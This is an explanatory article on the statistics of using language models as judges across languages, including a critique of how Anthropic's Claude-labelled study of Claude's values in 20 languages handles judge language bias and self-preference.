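# When the judging model shares the language biases of the model it judges

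## How a judge's errors can hide or create a difference between languages

A model judge is a language model that labels, scores or compares texts, usually texts that another language model wrote. Researchers use judges to rank chatbots, check answers for mistakes and count which values a model expresses. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) credits the term to Lianmin Zheng and colleagues in 2023.

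Researchers now also use models to judge text in languages other than English. Suppose a model labels a chatbot's replies and finds that they express caution 42% of the time in English and 56% of the time in Hindi. The replies may really differ by 14 points. The gap may also come from a language bias in the judge, meaning a tendency to treat the same content differently depending on the language. These explanations are harder to tell apart when the judge and chatbot belong to one model family (models from one developer that share training data, methods or a base model), as in Anthropic's study of Claude in 20 languages, where Claude also did the labelling. Two related models could plausibly misread Hindi in the same way, and then nothing in the labels would look odd.

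### What a judge does

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) describe a judge as a model that receives a text and a prompt. The prompt gives the model a role, the criteria and the format for its verdict.

Researchers use models as judges mostly because human readers are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics count how many words a text shares with a reference answer, which works badly for open-ended replies. Fu and Liu add that people who can annotate in several languages are hard to find. Researchers are therefore most tempted to use a model in the languages where the fewest people can check it. According to the 2026 survey, early evidence that GPT-4 agreed with human judgement more than 80% of the time came from English. The survey's search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, found 650 papers that mention the method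 but only 33 that apply it in multilingual or lower-resource settings, many of them with a single judge.

In pointwise judging, the judge gives a single text a score or a label, while in pairwise judging it picks the better of two texts, sometimes with the option of a tie. If a judge overrates every Hindi text by the same amount, Hindi scores will be higher in a pointwise study. A pairwise study that compares two Hindi replies won't be affected, because the error favors both equally. Value labels, which mark whether a reply expresses a value such as warmth or caution, are pointwise.

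### Agreement across languages is not accuracy

One way to look for language bias is to give a judge the same content in several languages and see whether the verdicts match. The usual statistic is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Fu and Liu treat each language as a separate rater, so one model judging in four languages counts as four raters.

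Here is a small invented case. A judge decides whether each of five replies is cautious, in four languages.

| Reply | English | Hindi | Spanish | Turkish | Matching pairs (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 4 | no | no | no | no | 6 |
| 5 | no | no | no | no | 6 |

Four languages make six pairs per reply, and 24 of the 30 pairs across the five replies match, so observed agreement is 0.8. Half of the 20 labels are "yes", so two labels drawn at random would match with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

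If every "yes" were changed to "no" and every "no" to "yes", kappa would still be 0.6, though at least one of the two sets of labels, original or swapped, must be badly wrong. Fu and Liu write that high consistency can result from "uniformly incorrect judgments".

Kappa also ignores which language the disagreements fall in. If the Turkish "no" on reply 2 were in the Hindi column instead, kappa would still be 0.6, but the judge would find caution in 20% of the Hindi replies and 60% of the others. Kappa can also be very low when nearly all the labels are the same. If 19 of the 20 labels were "yes", 90% of pairs would match, but chance agreement would be 90.5%, so kappa would be slightly below zero.

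### The measurement formula

To know what a judge does to a comparison, one needs its error rates in each language. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge marks as present. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it marks as absent. If p is the true rate of a label in some language, then on average

measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Take 100 replies of which 40 are cautious, and a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. It finds 36 of the 40. It also raises a false alarm on 6 of the other 60, so it reports 42. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rearrange the formula into a form that is more useful for comparisons:

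measured rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

The first term is a floor, the rate the judge would report if no reply had the property. The bracket in front of p is a slope, which sets how much of a real change in p appears in the reported rate. A judge that answers "yes" to everything has a slope of zero and reports 100% whatever the value of p. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this equation the "classical misclassification relationship". A researcher who uses human labels to estimate the two error rates can solve it for p.

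The three cases below use invented numbers for English and Hindi.

| Case | True rates (English, Hindi) | Sensitivity / specificity in English | Sensitivity / specificity in Hindi | Measured rates (English, Hindi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Equal errors | 50%, 30% | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 50%, 34% |
| (b) Unequal errors | 40%, 40% | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.95 / 0.7 | 42%, 56% |
| (c) Unequal errors | 50%, 30% | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.75 | 45%, 44.5% |

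In case (a), the judge is equally accurate in both languages, but a 20-point gap still shrinks to 16. False alarms can happen only in replies without caution, and misses only in replies with it. Hindi has more replies without caution, so it gets more false alarms, which move its measured rate up towards the English one. The slope is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so the measured gap is 0.8 × 20 = 16 points.

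Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, found shrinkage of this sort in real value labels. They compared a trained text classifier with expert labels on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos, originally in nine languages, and computed 684 differences between pairs of languages across 19 values. When the classifier's thresholds were set to get the overall totals right, the differences shrank by about 40%. Some of that shrinkage may not be due to classifier error. Each language had its own team of annotators, and a classifier can't detect differences in the teams' habits from the text. The share of sentences carrying a value ranged from 30% in French and English to 86% in Hebrew, and the classifier was given only English translations.

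A judge that errs at the same rates in two languages can shrink a gap between them but cannot reverse it, as long as it does better than chance. Yeste and Rosso found a reversal between two kinds of text when they used a small language model, Gemma-2-9B, as the labeller. The experts found the value of stimulation (novelty, excitement) 4.8 points more often in manifestos than in news, while Gemma found it 3.2 points more often in news, so Gemma's error rates must have differed between the two.

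Case (b) is the Hindi and English study from the start of this section. The replies are equally cautious in both languages. In Hindi, the judge is slightly better at detecting caution but much more likely to label a reply cautious when it isn't, and this alone produces a 14-point difference between the languages. Across both languages, 85% of the judge's labels are correct, which many papers would report as validation of the judge.

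In case (c), the real gap is 20 points, but the judge reports a gap of half a point. It misses a fifth of the cautious English replies and wrongly labels a quarter of the non-cautious Hindi replies as cautious. A reader would conclude that the model behaves the same way in both languages.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule that the measured gap between two groups equals the true gap plus the difference between their net errors. A group's net error is its false alarms minus its misses, as a share of all its replies. In case (c), the net error is −5 points in English and +14.5 in Hindi, which hides 19.5 points of the true 20-point gap.

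Crayton compared prompts rather than languages, but the same algebra applies. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, under six prompts that applied different kinds of pressure, and an automatic scorer marked the unsupported claims. In an audit of 288 responses, the scorer's F1, a common summary of misses and false alarms, was 0.916. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. These rates are rough because the audit had only 48 responses per prompt, and a test could not rule out that they were equal. In a separate and more telling check on 300 matched cases, a 9.3-point difference between two prompts fell to 2.3 points when a separate language model relabelled the same responses, and the interval around 2.3 included zero. No human checked the new labels, so 2.3 points can't be taken as the true difference either.

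*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often errors in a model's labels change a study's conclusion. It redid 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. With the best models in the test, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. Missed differences were more common than invented ones, as one would expect from shrinkage. Today's models are much stronger, and the risk of a wrong conclusion fell as annotation accuracy rose. But the task explained more of the variation in risk than the model's performance did, and the risk was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance.

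### Three effects that a single judge mixes together

So far the judge's errors have depended only on the language. They can also depend on who wrote the text. That gives three separate effects:

- Language bias: the judge treats one language differently, whoever wrote the reply. Statisticians would call it an interaction of judge and language.
- Family preference: the judge treats replies by models of its own family differently, in every language alike. This is an interaction of judge and author.
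- Language-dependent family preference: the judge's treatment of its own family changes with the language. This is an interaction of judge, author and language.

If the effects simply add up, the rate that a judge reports for one author in one language is

measured rate = overall level + judge + author + language + (author × language) + (judge × language) + (judge × author) + (judge × author × language)

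If one model wrote all the replies and one judge labelled them, subtracting the English rate from the Hindi rate cancels the overall level, the judge term, the author term and the judge × author term (family preference), because each is the same in both languages. For example, if a judge adds 4 points to its own family's replies in both languages, true rates of 40% and 30% become 44% and 34%, and the gap is still 10 points. If it adds 4 points in the language with the higher rate and 9 in the other, the rates become 44% and 39%, and the gap halves to 5 points.

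Real errors do not simply add up, so a constant family preference can shrink a real difference between languages, although it cannot create one. The preference might lower the judge's specificity, meaning that the judge more often credits models from its own family with good qualities their replies lack. If specificity drops from 0.9 to 0.8 in both languages of case (a), the slope drops from 0.8 to 0.7 and the 20-point gap is measured as 14 points. If there is no real gap, the measured gap is zero whatever the slope. This assumes that the same model wrote the replies in both languages. If a Claude model wrote the English replies and a GPT model the Hindi ones, an ordinary family preference would show up as a language gap.

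A judge can make more errors on one model's answers than on another's for reasons other than family preference. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judges assessed reasoning on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Gemma 4 31B, a judge from Gemma's own family, put it 11.5 points behind. That judge recognised 97.5% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. Mistral Large, an unrelated judge, also put Gemma behind, by 12.7 points. Something about the Gemma answers misled both judges, and family had little to do with it. Without the second judge, the error could have been mistaken for a bias against the judge's own family.

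### The experiment that would separate them

Separating the three effects requires a fully crossed experiment, in which every judge labels every author's replies in every language. The smallest version has two judges, two authors and two languages. The example below uses invented rates of caution for two model families, A and B.

| Judge | Author | English | Hindi | Hindi minus English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
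| A | A | 44% | 65% | 21 |
| B | A | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| A | B | 40% | 46% | 6 |
| B | B | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Judge B makes no errors here. Author A really is 10 points more cautious in Hindi, and author B is equally cautious in both languages. Judge A has all three faults. It adds 6 points to any Hindi reply, 4 points to any reply from its own model family, and another 5 points to its own family's Hindi replies.

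A study with judge A and author A alone would report a 21-point gap. Adding judge B's scores for the same replies shows that 11 of those points depend on the judge, but not whether judge A gives higher scores to all Hindi replies or only to Hindi replies by its own family. On author B's replies, the two judges' gaps differ by 6 points, so 6 of the 11 points are language bias and the other 5 depend on the match between judge and author. The constant 4-point family preference does not appear in the last column.

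Two families still leave some ambiguity, because the same 5 points would appear if judge B were the one scoring its own family's Hindi replies too high. A real experiment therefore needs more families.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, ran a crossed experiment with four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), but did not include language as a factor. Each judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts. Their main lesson is that a test for self-preference should compare different judges on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the other three. Measured this way, all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Testing only whether the Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers to other families' answers is less informative, because Qwen's answers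 were the strongest and a fair judge would prefer them too. Scores from that test had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the family that wrote the answers. Showing both orders was essential, because the judge changed its choice in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places.

When such a design is extended to more languages, the most important further requirement is a set of human labels in each language. If judges A and B both added 8 points to every Hindi reply, every Hindi cell in the table would rise by 8, and the rise would look like better replies. Crossing judges reveals only the errors on which they differ, and models from different developers may well share a weakness in languages with little training text.

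Each cell also needs more than one observation. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) used a fully crossed design with one observation per cell, so it could not separate the highest-order interaction from random error. In the table above, that interaction is the language-dependent family preference. Running the same judge again on the same replies is not enough. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on designs of this kind, points out that agreement between runs supports conclusions only about that one prompt and model. The experiment needs many different instructions, and preferably several wordings of the judge's prompt.

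It would also have to be large, because the 5-point effect in the table is a difference between differences between differences, and all eight cells add sampling noise. If each cell held different replies, estimating the effect to within 5 points either way would take roughly 3,000 replies per cell. Fewer are needed if the judges label the same replies, because much of the noise then cancels.

The nearest thing to this experiment is *PRIMEAPE*, a test set for judges that includes human preferences for all 2,205 pairs of replies. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve judges compare replies from five models per instruction in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. In nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related author, the judge favoured replies by its own model or family more than human annotators and unrelated judges did. They also report that the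 biases they measured vary by language.

That is suggestive, but the design cannot establish how family preference changes with language. Only 20 instructions are common to all seven languages. The replies outside English came mostly from newer model versions than the English ones, so comparing English with Hindi also means comparing different model versions. The human labels are also hard to compare across languages. When asked which of two replies sounded more natural, annotators declared a tie in 2.5% of Hindi comparisons and 95.1% of French ones. The replies may really have differed that much, or the annotators may have applied the instructions differently. In the second case, an error in the human labels would look like a language bias in the judges.

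## Claude labelling Claude's values in 20 languages

Anthropic published *Claude's values across models and languages* on 13 July 2026. The study covers 309,815 real conversations in the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Claude models wrote the replies, and a Claude model labelled the values in them. The study's main finding about language is that Claude expresses the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian.

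Three closely related models wrote the replies, but only one model judged them, so the labels alone can't show whether a difference between languages comes from the judge's bias or from the replies. Anthropic's evidence on this comes from a translation test, a manual review and a comparison with people's impressions of the models.

### Where the list of values came from

The labels go back to an earlier Anthropic study, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which examined the values Claude expresses in ordinary use. Language models read the conversations and named the values they found in Claude's replies, rather than working from a psychologist's list, and the researchers organised the names into a taxonomy. The study defines a value as a normative consideration that a reply states or demonstrates. A value is therefore a property of the text, and the labeller doesn't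 need to judge what Claude "really" cares about.

According to the news site AI News, the team began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They removed purely factual exchanges and kept 308,210, or about 44%. These yielded 3,307 values. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many kinds of conversation, while many others were tied to particular contexts.

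Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the model's extractions. This suggests that the values it listed were mostly correct, but not that it extracts values equally well in every language. If reviewers start from the model's list, they can reject values that aren't there but may not notice values it missed. An overall accuracy figure can also hide poor results in one language. If Hindi supplied 5% of the checked values, and the model got 24% of those wrong and everything else right, overall accuracy would still be 98.8%.

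The figure also comes from a different task. In 2025 the model named whatever values it saw, whereas in 2026 Claude had to decide, for each conversation, whether each value on a fixed list was present.

### From conversations to four axes

Anthropic's researchers grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones. They then sampled conversations in which someone had given Claude a subjective task, using an analysis tool that runs on Claude and is meant to protect users' privacy. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The researchers sampled roughly 5,000 conversations for each of the 60 combinations of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages.

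For every conversation, the tool had Claude mark each of the 339 values as present or absent in the reply, which produced about 105 million labels. The Decoder identifies the labeller as Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic used the same process to record the values the user expressed, the task and the topic, and then controlled for all three statistically. Without these controls, Claude might look warmer in one language because more people using it ask for comfort after a breakup.

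The last step was dimensionality reduction, a family of techniques that replace many variables with a few that capture as much of their variation as possible. Values that tend to occur together end up on the same side of an axis, and values that tend to exclude them end up on the other side. Anthropic kept four axes:

- Deference vs. Caution sets accommodation and respect for the user's preferences against harm reduction and responsible guidance.
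- Warmth vs. Rigor sets encouragement and positive framing against accuracy and transparency.
- Depth vs. Brevity sets nuance and critical thinking against brevity and compliance.
- Candor vs. Execution sets honesty and intellectual humility against optimization and a focus on results.

The names are a little misleading because only some of these pairs are opposites. According to The Decoder, deferential replies tended to be less cautious, and warm replies tended to be less rigorous. But a single conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution.

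Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. If the 339 labels were unrelated and varied equally, any four dimensions would capture about 1.2%, so the axes pick up real structure in the labels. But the other 85% lies outside them, so two languages could score the same on all four axes and still differ in many of the values Claude expresses.

### The differences between models and languages

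Anthropic gives each model's average position in standard deviations (σ), where one σ is the typical spread between individual conversations.

| Model | Deference vs. Caution | Warmth vs. Rigor | Depth vs. Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | deference, 0.14σ | warmth, 0.17σ | brevity, 0.14σ |
| Opus 4.6 | deference, 0.09σ | rigor, 0.10σ | brevity, 0.08σ |
| Opus 4.7 | caution, 0.24σ | rigor, about 0.07σ (implied) | depth, 0.23σ |

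On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans towards candor and Opus 4.6 towards execution.

Anthropic acknowledges that these differences are small. The largest in the table is 0.38σ, between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on caution. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Each model supplied a third of the conversations, so the three positions on an axis should average about zero, which implies a figure for Opus 4.7 from the other two. That figure puts Opus 4.7 slightly behind Opus 4.6 on rigor, although Anthropic's text describes Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most towards rigor.

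For languages, the text names those that stand out on each axis:

| Axis | Towards the first pole | Towards the second pole |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth vs. Brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor vs. Execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differ most between languages on Warmth vs. Rigor and Candor vs. Execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude shows warmth through polite language, jokes and praise for the user's ideas or work. In English and Russian, it more often challenges an assumption, corrects a detail or asks for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and might come away with different ideas of how good it is.

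Sampling error is a minor concern here. Each language has about 15,500 conversations, so if these are independent, the margin of error on a difference between two languages is about 0.02σ. But a large sample doesn't reduce a judge's bias, and it makes even a small bias statistically significant.

### Where the judge enters

The axis measures the balance between warmth and rigor, so a language can move towards warmth because the judge labels more warmth or because it labels less rigor. Suppose that English and Hindi replies both contain, on average, two warm values and two rigorous ones. In English, the judge labels 90% of each, for a balance of 1.8 − 1.8 = 0. In Hindi, it labels 90% of the warm values but only 70% of the rigorous ones, for a balance of 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4 towards warmth. Hindi looks warmer even though the judge has not overcounted warmth in either language. This error seems plausible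 because praise is easy to spot, whereas recognising a careful correction requires following the argument.

A modest error could produce effects of the size in the models table. If the judge finds a value in 30% of replies, an extra 5 percentage points of false alarms in one language would move that language by 0.11σ on that label. Adding labels together averages out random mistakes, but not mistakes in the same direction. If an axis counts five such labels, with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair, and all five have the same 5-point error, the language would move by 0.18σ, slightly more than Sonnet 4.6's lean towards warmth.

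The judge also helped to create the axes, because they come from values that Claude *labelled* as occurring together, which may differ from the values that do occur together. If a judge notices a friendly tone and then labels warmth, encouragement and positivity together out of habit, it will strengthen the warmth axis. Psychologists call this the halo effect in human raters. The behavioral descriptions, such as humor in Hindi or requests for evidence in Russian, also come from the judge, which wrote a short description each time it labelled a value. They therefore illustrate the findings but do not corroborate them.

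#### Errors in the controls

Anthropic writes that the language differences hold "given the same kind of request". That claim depends on the controls, which Claude also labelled. Errors in those labels can undermine the claim even if Claude is equally accurate in every language.

Suppose 60% of Hindi users and 40% of English users write warmly, and Claude replies warmly to 70% of warm users and 20% of the rest in both languages. Its replies are warm 50% of the time in Hindi and 40% in English. The difference in users explains the whole 10-point gap, so a perfect control for user warmth would remove it. If the judge classifies only 80% of users correctly, comparing users with the same label still leaves a gap of 6.5 points. Claude responds to how users actually write, and of the users the judge marks as warm, 86% are warm in Hindi but only 73% in English. The leftover gap would look like a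 difference in Claude's behavior, even if every label on the replies were right.

But if the judge mistakes ordinary Hindi courtesy for warmth in both the user's message and the reply, controlling for user warmth will remove part of the error. So the controls could leave the Hindi result too large or too small, and the sample size doesn't indicate which.

#### Sonnet 4.6 as judge and author

Sonnet 4.6 wrote a third of the replies it labelled. If it favoured its own writing equally in every language, that would distort the comparison between models but mostly cancel out between languages, because each language has the same share of Sonnet replies. It would be a harder problem if Sonnet treated its own writing differently in Hindi and English, because that effect would not cancel out.

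Anthropic's data could partly test for self-preference. If the gap in warmth between Hindi and English were much wider in Sonnet's replies than in those of the two Opus models, self-preference would be one possible cause. A similar gap in all three would make it less likely, but the three models might still share a way of writing Hindi that Sonnet mislabels.

A shared misreading could also push the result in either direction. Sonnet might mistake a conventional Hindi courtesy for special warmth, which would exaggerate the difference. Or it might treat real warmth as normal for Claude's Hindi and leave it unlabelled, which would shrink the difference.

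#### Uneven training data

Anthropic suggests that uneven training data may explain its results. Claude has much more text to learn from in some languages than in others, and training it to express consistent values may work better where data is abundant. This is a reasonable explanation of how Claude writes, but it applies equally well to how Claude reads, and the labeller is also a Claude model. The labels themselves may therefore vary with language. There is some evidence for this concern, because other judges have given identical content higher scores in Hindi and Arabic than in English. But those judges mostly scored quality, which is different from labelling warmth.

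Dutch ranks ahead of English and several other languages with far more speakers for candor, so the rankings do not fit the idea that Claude simply misses rigor and candor wherever it has less text. A judge with a language bias could still produce that ranking, but its bias would have to be more specific than doing worse in smaller languages.

#### Do the results match people's impressions?

The method's results match what people already thought of the models, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the labels are "tracking something real". Users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models. Staff thought it relatively transparent, honest and humble, and associated Opus 4.6 with brevity. Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch.

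The judge's labels probably aren't random, since a random judge would be unlikely to put Sonnet 4.6 towards warmth and Opus 4.7 towards caution. But this argument concerns differences between models, and a language bias could leave those unchanged. If the judge added 0.2σ of warmth to every Hindi conversation, all three models' warmth scores would rise by the same amount, because each has the same share of Hindi conversations. The models would still be in the right order, but their Hindi responses would appear warmer than they are.

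This check is weak even for the models. The Decoder points out that matching profiles Anthropic itself had described is not independent confirmation. Anthropic's staff know what they were trying to train. The match is also imperfect. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 is known for rigor, but its implied position is slightly less rigorous than that of Opus 4.6. A comparable check for languages would be to ask people who regularly use Claude in both Hindi and English whether it seems warmer in Hindi, preferably before they have heard the result.

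### What the translated conversations can test

The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked the judge for language bias with a manual review of the method and a test on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. It adds that Anthropic does not rule out remaining language-dependent biases. The Decoder does not name the eight languages or the translator, and it gives no agreement figures.

The value of a manual review depends on which languages the reviewer reads. Someone who reads only English can check the English labels, or check other labels against an English translation, but can't tell whether a Hindi phrase is affectionate or merely correct. Manual review also takes a lot of work. If the judge's specificity for warmth is about 0.9, estimating it to within 5 percentage points either way takes roughly 140 replies without warmth in each language, or about 2,800 replies across 20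 languages, and warmth is only one of 339 values.

The translation test is more directly relevant because it compares the same conversation in two languages, such as English and Hindi, which keeps the task, topic and substance of the reply constant. If the judge labels the Hindi version warm but not the English one, it is responding either to the language or to something the translator changed. The test needs no human labels, and it removes the biggest problem with the main sample, that people have different conversations in different languages.

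The size of the bias this test could detect depends on the number of conversation pairs per language. The Decoder's wording leaves unclear whether each of the 800 conversations went into all eight languages or the 800 were split among them. If the difference between a conversation's two scores typically varies by 0.5σ, the margin of error on the average difference would be about 0.035σ with 800 pairs per language and about 0.1σ with 100. The larger margin is the size of Opus 4.6's lean towards rigor, so the smaller test could miss a bias that matters. In either case, the test covers only eight of the 20 languages.

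A more basic limitation is that translated replies differ from the replies Claude writes in those languages. Translators tend to carry over the sentence patterns and habits of the original, a style linguists call "translationese". *Multilingual & Cultural Annotation* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, warns that translated benchmarks test translationese rather than understanding of the native language. Similarly, a model that judges values might read translated Hindi perfectly well and still misread Hindi that Claude wrote for a Hindi speaker.

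An invented example shows how much this could hide. Suppose 30% of the replies Claude writes directly in Hindi open with a courteous formula that Hindi readers regard as ordinary manners, but the judge always marks it as warmth. If 60% of replies are not otherwise warm, and the formula is equally common among them, the judge adds 18 percentage points of false warmth (0.3 × 0.6). The formula appears in only 2% of replies translated from English, because the English originals had nothing like it. The translation test would then find a bias of 1.2 points (0.02 × 0.6), and the researchers might conclude that the judge was nearly fair.

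Translation can also change how polite a reply is. Hindi has three words for "you": the intimate or blunt *tū*, the familiar *tum* and the respectful *āp*, and verbs change to match. English has one word, so anyone translating an English reply into Hindi must add a level of respect that the original did not specify. Translating from Hindi into English mostly removes the distinction. If the judge labels the two versions differently, it may have misread the Hindi or correctly detected something that only the Hindi contains.

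This matters for Anthropic's result because Anthropic lists polite language as one of the features of warmth in Hindi and Arabic. But polite pronouns alone can't explain the ranking, since Russian also has a respectful "you" and is at the rigorous end. If courtesy is misleading the judge, the cause must be something more specific, perhaps set phrases or the way a reply introduces criticism.

The choice of translator matters for the same reason. If Claude translated the conversations, the Hindi would be closer to the replies in the main study, but a Claude judge would probably find it easy to read. If Claude got a meaning wrong as a translator, it might get it wrong again as a judge, and the two labels would match. A human translator would avoid that problem but would produce Hindi that is less like Claude's.

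Translating in both directions would be more informative. Researchers could translate Claude's Hindi replies to Hindi speakers into English, then compare the result with the English-to-Hindi test. If the replies still look unusually warm in English, the warmth is probably in what they say, not only in their Hindi forms of address. If the warmth disappears, it was in the wording, and only fluent Hindi speakers can judge whether it was warmth or politeness.

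A judge from another developer would help with the part of the problem that is specific to Claude. Anthropic has used one before, when grading political even-handedness. It presumably can't send private conversations to a competitor, but it could label them on its own servers with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Even a few hundred native replies per language, labelled by such a model and by two or three fluent speakers, would be better evidence about Hindi and Arabic than another 300,000 conversations labelled by Claude alone.

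## One judge, the same answers, 25 languages

The Decoder's account of Anthropic's translation test gives no agreement figures, but Fu and Liu published some for five other judges in 2025. They gave each judge the same answers in several languages and measured how often its verdicts matched across languages. The judges decided whether answers were correct. That task differs from labelling warmth, but its verdicts can be checked against an answer key.

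### The test

The judges were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, and Aya-Expanse-32B, which Cohere built to work in many languages. All are well behind today's models. The five tasks were question answering, mathematics, translation, summarization and dialogue. Together they cover 25 languages, but no single task covers them all. Summarization covers 18 and dialogue only four.

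Fu and Liu had the judges grade reference answers, which the makers of each data set supply as correct, rather than a chatbot's replies. A chatbot may answer better in German than in Thai, and a judge that marked its German answers higher would then be right. The reference answers are meant to have the same content in every language, so a perfect judge would accept all of them, or grade them all 5 out of 5. Wrong answers that match across many languages would have been hard to obtain.

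Without wrong answers, the test measures only sensitivity. A judge that accepted everything would get full marks.

The instructions were in English and named the language of the answer. The table shows the five judges' average results when they had to say "correct" or "incorrect".

| Task | Right answers accepted | Average kappa | Lowest and highest kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 68% | 0.33 | 0.17 (GPT-3.5), 0.54 (GPT-4o) |
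| Dialogue | 81% | 0.30 | 0.21 (GPT-3.5), 0.38 (Aya) |
| Question answering | 92% | 0.25 | 0.07 (Llama), 0.37 (GPT-4o) |
| Mathematics | 71% | 0.19 | 0.10 (Llama), 0.26 (Qwen) |
| Translation | 84% | 0.13 | 0.08 (Qwen), 0.17 (GPT-4o) |

Fu and Liu put the average kappa at about 0.3, but the individual results average 0.24 for these verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5, which give a judge more ways to be inconsistent. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge on both.

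Verdicts in European languages tended to match the English ones best. On question answering, kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On mathematics, Llama's verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002, which is no better than chance. Fu and Liu suggest that the judges had seen more text in the European languages, which are also closer to English.

### What a low kappa means here

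Some of these very low kappas come from judges that hardly ever changed their verdict between languages. Because every answer was right, the share of answers accepted is also the share of "correct" labels. That share and kappa together give a rough estimate of how often the judge gave the same verdict in two languages.

GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in question answering. Two labels drawn at random would match with probability 0.977² + 0.023² = 0.955, which leaves only 0.045 for kappa to measure. A kappa of 0.14 means that the judge achieved 14% of that remainder, so the verdicts matched 0.955 + 0.14 × 0.045 = 96% of the time. The same calculation gives very different answers for other judges:

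| Judge and task | Right answers accepted | Kappa | Matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 98% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Llama, translation | 54% | 0.15 | 58% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |

The first two have nearly the same kappa, although one judge almost always repeated its verdict and the other did so only slightly more often than chance. GPT-4o has the best kappa in the study, yet on question answering it changed its verdict about five times as often as GPT-3.5.

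Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had the same problem with reference answers and call the near-zero kappas an artefact. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives the opposite warning, that raw agreement makes judges look too consistent when one label dominates. Both are right, and the solution is to include wrong answers.

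When comparing languages, the direction of the disagreements matters more than their number, because a systematic lean towards one language shifts the measured difference, while random disagreement only makes it less clear. Zhou, Resck and colleagues report large leans of this kind in pointwise scores in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*.

Kappa doesn't distinguish the two, but the raw disagreement rate limits how large the lean can be. GPT-3.5's verdicts on question answering differed between languages in 4% of cases, so its acceptance rates in two languages can differ by at most 4 points on average. For GPT-4o on summaries, the limit is 21 points. Published tests of this kind should report the acceptance rate in each language alongside kappa.

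### Larger judges and multilingual training

Fu and Liu found that larger models were not reliably more consistent. They tried versions of Qwen with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and on translation the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest one. Aya's multilingual training gave it no clear advantage either, but this is weak evidence about multilingual training in general because Aya differs from the other judges in many other ways. Aya was especially inconsistent when judging mathematics, perhaps because it was weak at the subject itself.

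A better test is to train the same models in different ways. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) translated a collection of 100,000 graded English replies into Spanish and Basque. They trained judges with 8 billion parameters on one language or on all three. The table gives the average correlation between the judges' scores and those of the benchmark, where 1 is perfect.

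| Language of the test | Trained on that language only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.840 | 0.793 |
| Spanish | 0.771 | 0.785 |
| Basque | 0.724 | 0.766 |

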